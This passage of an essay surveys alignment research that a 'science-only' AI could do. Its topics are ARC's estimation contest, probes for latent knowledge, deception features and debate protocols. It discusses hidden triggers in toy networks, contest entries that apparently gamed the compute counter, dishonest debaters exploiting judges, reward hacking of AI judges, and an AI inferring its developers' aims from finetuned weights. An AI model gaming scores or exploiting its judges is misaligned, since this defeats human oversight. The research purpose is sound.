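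The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve. For a single ReLU unit with a standard bell-curve input, a formula gives the average as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Averaging the unit's output over 100 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.06. Wu and colleagues extend the formula approach to whole networks by approximating the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before. They summarize each distribution using averages and the correlations between pairs of units. More precise versions add correlations among three or four units.

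For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, they prove that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used ReLU. In networks of width 256, sampling's squared error was about 1,000 times that of their best methods with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four, for the same amount of arithmetic.

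The algorithm did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with an error below 30%. At such low probabilities, sampling is worse than guessing zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also suggests using the estimates to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred during training. Training on estimates like these worked in a small demonstration, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

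None of this applies to a useful network yet. The method assumes that only simple correlations matter, but training can make particular complicated ones important. ARC hopes to follow a network through training and update the explanation at each step. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues point out that such descriptions exist for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. A chatbot's inputs are whatever people type, so a description of them would be a model of humans.

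### An open contest

ARC then turned the problem into a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants write an algorithm that estimates the average outputs of random networks using a fixed amount of computation, and the lowest squared error wins. ARC encouraged them to use language models, because some of its core problems now seem open to progress by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". Few alignment problems are better suited to a science-only AI, because the question, the networks and the score contain almost no information about people.

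A precise score still needs supervision. ARC warned entrants that software could trick the program that counts their computation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that when the contest's first phase closed in August 2026, a final rescoring removed two entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. The census is an unofficial summary that a participant wrote with help from a language model.

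ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling, but so far the more successful published entries have used it. They ran the networks on carefully spaced inputs and skipped parts that rarely affected the result. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, where the errors of mechanistic estimates accumulate. According to jamesrahenry, one team reduced the error of a version of Wu and colleagues' method by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that from well-spaced inputs. These results may only mean that nobody has found the best algorithm yet. The sampling entries also used a lot of mathematics about the networks, so they didn't treat the networks as black boxes.

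The second phase accepts entries until 17 October 2026 and uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their methods depends on the ratio of depth to width, which has fallen from 1/8 to 1/64, so ARC's methods should work better on these networks.

### Whether results on toy tasks carry over

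In the contest, a result on small networks didn't carry over to deeper ones. Wu and colleagues had already seen signs of this at eight layers, where their most detailed method did worse than sampling. The methods that explained smaller, related networks also failed on the 432-parameter network.

Modular addition gives mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same algorithm. The rotation method appears in both transformers and recurrent networks, which suggests that some algorithms are natural solutions that many networks find. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which changes to the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. One-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer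 transformers used far fewer. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm lies behind these differences. Even if it does, an inspector who knew only the transformer's version couldn't assume that another network worked the same way in detail.

Other arithmetic is harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that not every modular operation has a neat formula for the network to learn. Measuring how few frequencies dominate is a good way to track grokking in addition, but for multiplication it is more useful to measure whether sines or cosines dominate. If the measure has to change between addition and multiplication, researchers will probably need many new ones for a language model.

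Researchers also choose toy tasks because they already know what a good solution looks like. Anyone who knew the trigonometric identities could easily recognize them in the addition network, but researchers have no list of algorithms to look for in a model that writes legal advice.

ARC has a good argument for working on small networks anyway. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand a network with a few hundred parameters. Failures on small networks are therefore more informative than successes. If nobody can explain a network with 432 parameters, complete explanations of models with billions are a long way off, but explaining the small network would remove only one obstacle. The argument applies only to complete understanding, since an inspector might find one dangerous mechanism in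 a large model without explaining the rest.

In the post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director explains a return to the organization in 2026 and gives its plan about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not. A science-only AI could help most with the second assumption, because it could search for explanations on a scale that human researchers can't, but it couldn't find short explanations for networks that don't have them.

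### Alignment questions without people

Toy tasks can be useful for testing methods even if explanations of toy networks don't carry over to larger ones. Goal misgeneralization, for example, can happen with no human values involved. Somebody could train a network to find the largest of four numbers, using only examples where the largest comes last. The shortcut "output the last number" would then fit the training data as well as the intended rule, which the experimenter knows exactly.

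A science-only AI could study which rule networks learn, how training settings affect this, and whether an inspector can identify the rule from the weights alone. A proof like Gross and colleagues', if it covered all inputs, would expose a network that takes the shortcut of copying the last number. With four random numbers from 0 to 63, the last is the largest (or tied for it) only 26% of the time, so no valid proof could guarantee that such a network has a higher accuracy.

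Toy tasks can also contain hidden triggers. Suppose somebody trains a network to add modulo 113 correctly except when the inputs are 77 and 5. A test of 1,000 random sums would miss this about 92% of the time. Researchers could see whether a mechanistic estimate reveals the exception, then check the estimate by running all 12,769 sums. They could also retrain the network to answer 77 + 5 correctly and check whether the hidden mechanism is gone or only suppressed, much as Nanda and colleagues tracked memorized answers during training.

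These experiments are easy to judge because researchers wrote down the intended rule before training. A chatbot trained on people's ratings might learn to give accurate answers or answers that raters like, and in training these are mostly the same answers. A method that distinguishes "largest" from "last" might also help distinguish these two rules, but the inspector would first have to recognize what the network has learned about raters.

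## Reading language models without the human concepts they represent

A language model that has learned to give the answers people want to hear may still represent the correct answer in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An inspector who could read that answer would notice when the model's output contradicted it. Researchers usually learn to read activations from statements that people have labelled true or false, which doesn't work for questions people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find the answers without labels, using only the logic of true and false. If logic were enough, a science-only AI could find out what a language model represents as true without knowing anything about people.

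### Truth defined by logic

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. It takes yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes out each one once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". CCS records the language model's activations as the model processes each version. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. This removes most of the difference that the words "Yes" and "No" make to the activations. The researchers hoped that the main remaining difference would be that one version is true and the other false.

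CCS next trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for a statement into a number between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version of a question and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalizes outputs where neither number is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if one is 1 and the other 0, it is zero.

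The loss is the same if true and false swap places, so CCS sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could also be used to identify the groups. If A and B are in different groups, "A and B" must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one.

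Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, but CCS stayed above 82% on that model. This could mean the model still represented the right answers while it gave wrong ones. However, a prompt that began with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

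### Planted words and Alice's opinion

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that many things other than truth satisfy the formula. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with a k, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so the probe gets a perfect score without any information about what is true. The paper also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be turned into one that sorts the questions in any other way and has the same loss.

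These theorems show that such probes exist, but training might still find the one for truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

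Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next added a sentence to each review saying what a character called Alice thought of it, again at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. They acknowledge a less interesting explanation, that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

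Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question. The prompt contained examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic and always mislabeled those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. When the final text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they still did well on other topics.

Adding more logical rules would help exclude the planted words. "Banana", for example, would be a poor stand-in for truth under a rule about "and". But Alice's beliefs can satisfy that rule, since a person with consistent beliefs who rejects B also rejects "A and B". Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps the models predict text from the internet. Logic that identifies a consistent set of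 beliefs therefore can't determine whose beliefs they are.

### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, a method that uses more than logical consistency. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the language model, scoring each set by αP − I. P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. If the labels mark which solutions to maths problems are correct, the model can use the pattern to predict a missing label, which it can't do if the labels are random. Calling every solution correct would also make the labels easy to predict, but it would create contradictions whenever two solutions to the same problem had different answers.

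The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, usually keeping a change only if it raises the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples.

| Task | CCS | Coherence maximization | Training on labels supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
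| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, another Claude model rated this assistant as highly as one trained on human labels.

This is a large improvement on CCS, but the labels come from concepts the model has already learned from human text. When Wen and colleagues asked the model which poems were better, without telling it that they preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They still want people to check that a model interprets its instructions as intended.

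Coherence also doesn't single out truth, since the same search can find either true answers or a particular group's opinions, depending on what someone asks for. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used it to infer how people in a given country or American political group would answer survey questions. A model given the inferred answers as examples predicted other answers as accurately as it did when given real survey results (71.7% against 71.2% for countries, and 81.9% against 81.0% for political groups).

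What the prompt asks for sometimes has little effect on the result. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. They didn't test coherence maximization itself, but they included a method that needs less compute and reportedly produces labels of similar accuracy. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods on questions whose answers they don't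 have.

People could instead pick the right set of beliefs from a list of candidates by checking each one against known facts. Each well-chosen question can halve the list, so ten questions could distinguish a thousand candidates. But this method can't separate the truth from what well-informed people believe, because the two differ only where those people are wrong, and there they can't supply the correct answer.

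A science-only AI could help with this by proving mathematical statements that most people would get wrong. A probe that tracks human opinion would mislabel these statements. It is uncertain whether a probe selected this way would also work outside mathematics. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter language model, the probe ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one 87% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the political statements, this kind of probe made the same mistake as the others.

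### Finding, tracing, naming and judging

An inspector might look for more than truth in a language model. Interpreting a model involves finding features in its activations, tracing their causes and effects, naming them, and judging whether they matter.

Many researchers use sparse dictionaries to find features. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations, and a dictionary is a long list of features. For example, a dictionary might describe each set of 1,000 activations as a sum of about 50 features from a list of 16,000. Training adjusts the list so that these sums come close to the real activations, with as few features as possible in each sum. This requires a lot of arithmetic, but nobody has to specify what any feature means.

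Researchers trace a feature by removing it, strengthening it or swapping it with another, and measuring how the later activations and the output change. A science-only AI could do this too, since it can measure a change in the probability of a word without knowing what the word means.

A person or a language model usually names a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active and writing a short label. At one minute each, labeling 16,000 features would take a person about 267 hours. A language model is much faster, but then people have to trust labels written by a system that models humans. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that these labels can also mislead, because they may describe when a feature is active but not what it causes. The evidence is one clear case and one weaker case in two models, and the paper doesn't estimate how common the problem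 is.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that produces names automatically. The lens calculates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's current and later output. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to capture what an activation generally makes the model likely to write. The lens can then list the tokens that any set of activations makes most likely.

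While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers removed the features that the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

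All of these calculations would work equally well if every token were a number. A science-only AI might then use the lens to find that token 48,213 was prominent while the model was writing code, and it could show that removing the feature changes the code. Someone who looked up the token and saw "secretly" would be alarmed at once, because they know what the word means.

Knowing the feature's name is still not enough to judge whether the feature matters. "Trick" is harmless when the model is summarizing a magic show but worrying when it is writing payroll software. When the model is reviewing someone else's code, "trick" might even be a good sign, since the model may have noticed the other programmer's trick. A science-only AI could work out that the payroll program sends a copy of every salary to an unknown address, but people would have to tell it whether the company had asked for that.

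### A feature for deception

This suggests that a science-only AI could find and trace features, while people name them and judge their importance. Deception is a hard test of this approach because it is what people most want to detect, and it seems to involve people most directly.

Farquhar and colleagues define dishonesty as producing text that contradicts the knowledge encoded in the model. This definition doesn't mention people. If a science-only AI had a reliable probe for the model's beliefs, it could look for a feature that is active when the output contradicts those beliefs, and check whether removing the feature makes the two match.

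However, the output also contradicts the model's beliefs when the model writes a fairy tale, plays a character or invents wrong options for a multiple-choice test, and nobody is deceived because the reader knows what to expect. The definition also does not cover the short report about the pump, in which every statement was true.

A better definition includes the listener: an agent deceives when it chooses a message because the message will make the listener's beliefs less accurate. The listener doesn't have to be human. A science-only AI could train small networks on a card game in which each player sees its own cards, sends a message about them and scores points if the other player guesses wrong. The experimenter knows every card and can measure every guess. The AI could look for features that represent what the other player believes, and test whether removing them stops the misleading messages.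 Burns and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can gain by lying, might still represent internally whether it is lying.

A science-only AI could therefore recognize deception by its computational role, without knowing what it is like to be deceived. This would be harder in a language model than in the card game, which has only one other player. A language model may represent the beliefs of its user, the writer of a quoted article and every character in a story, and the AI would have to find the features for the user's beliefs among these. It could probably narrow thousands of features to a few dozen candidates, which people could then test on examples such as a surprise party, a bluff in poker and a hidden fault in a program.

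The safety case for a science-only AI would be weaker by then, because the AI would have spent a lot of effort studying how one agent gives another false beliefs. Even if this research involves only card games, it is probably the kind of knowledge that Shah wanted to withhold.

### Concepts without names

People may not need a name for a concept to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the self-taught program AlphaZero that seem to go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, and all four got better at solving such positions.

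The chess study is the best evidence for the division of labour, because it showed that people could learn concepts from a system that had learned nothing from people. But the study had only four participants, all among the best players in the world, and chess makes it easy to tell whether somebody has learned a concept, because a strong program can check their moves. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents gives a reason to expect that some of a machine's concepts will match human ones without any teaching.

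Learning from examples would be less reliable for an unfamiliar kind of deception. Suppose a language model had learned a new way to mislead people, and a science-only AI had identified the feature responsible. The texts that best illustrated the feature would be the most misleading ones, and they could also mislead the people studying them. Those people would need to know independently what was true to understand the examples.

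### What the weights give away

Studying a language model could also teach a science-only AI about people. Wen and colleagues gave a language model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. With their method, the model chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for human annotators. Mahbub and colleagues' results show that language models also contain a lot of information about what people in different countries and political groups believe. An AI that could run such a model could learn about people just by asking it questions.

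A science-only AI could also learn about its overseers. Developers often finetune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that when the finetuning covers a narrow subject, simple tools can reveal that subject from the activations. An AI with access to both the original and finetuned models might therefore work out what the developers wanted to change.

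Replacing the tokens with numbers would make this harder, but the statistics of a language reveal much of its structure, and a capable AI might work out the rest. It would be safer for the AI to develop its methods on networks trained on synthetic tasks, and for people to apply them to language models. But methods that work on small networks often fail on larger ones, so the AI would need some feedback from real language models.

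People could give the AI only a score for each method, such as how accurately a sparse dictionary reproduced the activations. A thousand scores of 10 bits each contain at most 10,000 bits, about as much data as 200 words of text. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, roughly 100 million times as much. With only these scores, the AI would learn very little about people, but it would have a much harder time working out why a method had failed.

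## Debate: a proof about the protocol and an assumption about the judge

An inspector who can't read the correct answer in an AI's activations could ask a second AI to find mistakes in the first one's claims. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either. Part of the research is proving theorems about the rules of the debate, and a science-only AI could do much of this work. The rest is about how well people judge.

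### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play a game. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

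One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater called Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all 16. The debate could go like this:

1. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
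2. Bob, her opponent, challenges the second half. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges 13 to 16. Alice says one of 13 and 14 is prime, and one of 15 and 16.
4. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice says that 15 is the prime.
5. The judge notes that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice's total is false, at least one part will be false however she divides it, so Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If her total is true, she can divide it correctly every time and Bob can't win. For the numbers up to about a million, the debate would take 20 rounds instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number.

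Irving and colleagues prove that debate works for a very large class of problems when the judge is a fast program, meaning one that runs in polynomial time. If one AI shows this judge a solution, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game in which Alice and Bob alternate moves and a fast program decides who won.

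The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a wrong step. If the computation uses a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed gate and three for its inputs and output.

Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy because they don't expect real AI systems to play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also warns against concluding that people could supervise AI on every problem in PSPACE and argues that researchers should focus on learning.

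### Flaws that neither debater can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debaters with limited power face a problem called obfuscated arguments. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that she is wrong. She then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. He can only guess, so he will probably challenge a true statement and lose.

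Researchers ran into this problem in 2020, in experiments where people debated physics questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

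*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents the prover-estimator protocol, which keeps the debate short. Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They debate that part in the same way, and continue until a human judges the last one. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, with more points at stake when the error is bigger.

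In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the judge could check the statement Alice picks. If Alice says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, which averages to zero. So she can't gain on average by hiding a flaw that she can't locate herself. The proof shows that Bob can find good enough probabilities on average with not much more computation than Alice uses, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts.

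However, Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If Alice's claim depends on 100 parts, all true, he can insist that one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is then off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing from his errors. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each part's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all of its 100 parts has ρ = 100. If a claim needs the support of most studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4, however many studies there are.

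The guarantee for honest arguments also requires that Alice can answer every part correctly. If an argument fails either condition, the protocol may reject a true claim, but Bob can still defeat false ones on average. An earlier version of the main theorem was false because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the protocol. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob has a 26% chance of catching an error if he checks one at random, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten. If she says that only 50 studies support it, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him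 win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to error. Honesty is now the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements without any assumption about how they reach them. They note that all earlier theory of debate treated human judgement this way. Designing a substantially better protocol therefore requires an assumption about human judgement. A science-only AI could work out what follows from such an assumption, but it couldn't find out whether the assumption is true.

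### How well people judge

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Early results were mixed. In 2022, short debates about reading-comprehension questions didn't make judges more accurate, according to the review of early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. In a 2024 experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed with consultants more often, and became less accurate, as the consultants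 became more capable.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, and in the debates each AI had three turns of at most 100 words. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

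| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, group vote after debate | 43.1 | 62.5 |

Debate helped in both experiments, and a consultant arguing for the wrong answer could mislead many judges. Of Rahman and colleagues' judges who started with the right answer, only 49% still had it after hearing such a consultant. But an accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy can also depend heavily on the case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), it ranged from 72% for a story about a missing quarterback to 29% for one about a missing briefcase.

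These results don't directly test the theorems, because the judges had to decide the whole question after a short free-form argument. In the recursive protocols, the judge only has to be right about one small claim at the end. People may be much better at that, but somebody would have to measure it.

AI judges can't simply replace people in such measurements. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

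### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed British policies by text with an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

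This doesn't show that AI debaters would mislead a judge. Nobody argued against the AI in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, and the questions were about policy preferences, which have no correct answers to check against. The experiments also didn't test whether the truth gives one side an advantage when both sides in a debate are equally persuasive, which is what matters in that case.

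But the results are a problem for any protocol that relies on the judge to notice falsehoods. The AI's advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. In a debate, the opponent has to expose false claims, and a dishonest debater could try to make more of them than anyone can answer.

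Irving and colleagues deal with this by letting a debater win if they refute just one of the opponent's claims. They acknowledge that judges may find this rule unintuitive and still believe a liar's more convincing points. Short turns should also help by reducing the number of claims.

### What the verdicts teach the debaters

A human judge's verdict is process-level feedback, because it depends on how a debater defends an answer as well as on whether the answer is right. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah said that people could run debate with feedback on results alone, but it would then be a two-player game like AlphaZero's. Garrabrant wouldn't want to call that debate.

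Irving and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2018. They describe AlphaZero as a debate about the best move in Go, with the rules of the game as the judge instead of a human. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end. Training on such games teaches the players nothing about people, and neither would training on debates about prime numbers, which a program can judge.

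Human verdicts are different because they show which arguments people accept, even when the question is about physics. Each verdict contains at most one bit, so a million of them contain at most 125 kilobytes, but this small amount of data is exactly what the developers of a science-only AI want to withhold. People don't have time to judge a million debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. This predictor is a model of humans, and the debaters would be trained to find arguments that it accepts.

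Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this, because it has learned from human text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge for mathematical problems, with instructions to ignore persuasive language and watch for citations of nonexistent results. Carro and colleagues call their result the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also mention another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit their AI judge.

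### What a science-only AI could improve

A science-only AI therefore couldn't train by debating in front of human judges without learning about people, but it could design debates for other systems. It could search for protocols that need fewer judgements, prove limits on what any protocol can do, and check other researchers' proofs.

A science-only AI could also test debate protocols on artificial judges. Irving and colleagues did this with a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from six random pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who saw the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing a total of six pixels. The network then chose the right digit 88.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 74% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one digit in advance, so the experiment showed that this rule matters.

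The liar won mostly on a few digits. Making a 5 look like an 8 was particularly easy, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater couldn't show that a stroke of the 8 was missing. A science-only AI could find loopholes like this in thousands of artificial games, using judges with deliberately planted weaknesses.

How often a panel of judges is wrong depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose seven judges are each wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong only about 13% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time. A science-only AI can calculate both figures, but only experiments with people can show which is closer to the truth for real judges. Those experiments would have to be repeated with skilled debaters, who would look for the mistakes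 that the judges share.

People could give a science-only AI a few measured error rates for human judges without revealing much about human psychology. But an average error rate can be misleading when a debater is searching for the judges' mistakes. Suppose judges assess small claims correctly 99% of the time, and a dishonest debater can choose among 1,000 ways to present a false one. About ten of those ways would fool the judges. To find those ten first, researchers would need many experiments on people or an AI with a good model of them.

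Debates can avoid some of this by ending in claims that people can check mechanically. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, two AIs argue about a large change to a program until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up, so the debaters' persuasiveness makes little difference. A debate about whether the program treats its users fairly could end in a disagreement about what fairness requires, which the judge can't look up.

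## What the cases share, and how much alignment research resembles them

The table below shows how much knowledge of people each step requires in the cases so far, rated "none", "some" or "much". "Some" means people could supply the knowledge in a few sentences or numbers, such as a purpose or an acceptable error rate. "Much" means the step depends on details of what people want, believe or do.

| Case | Choosing | Defining | Solving | Judging |
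|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | Some | Some | None | Some |
| Natural latents conjecture | Some | None | None | Some |
| Logical induction | Some | None | None | None |
| Programs that cooperate | Some | None | None | Some |
| Obeying a shutdown button | Some | Some | None | Some |
| Keeping the operator fairly informed | Some | Much | Much | Much |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Some | Some | None | Some |
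| Certified electricity grid | Some | Much | Some | Much |
| Small networks explained | Some | None | None | None |
| Reading a language model | Some | Some | Some | Much |
| Debate protocols | Some | Some | None | Much |

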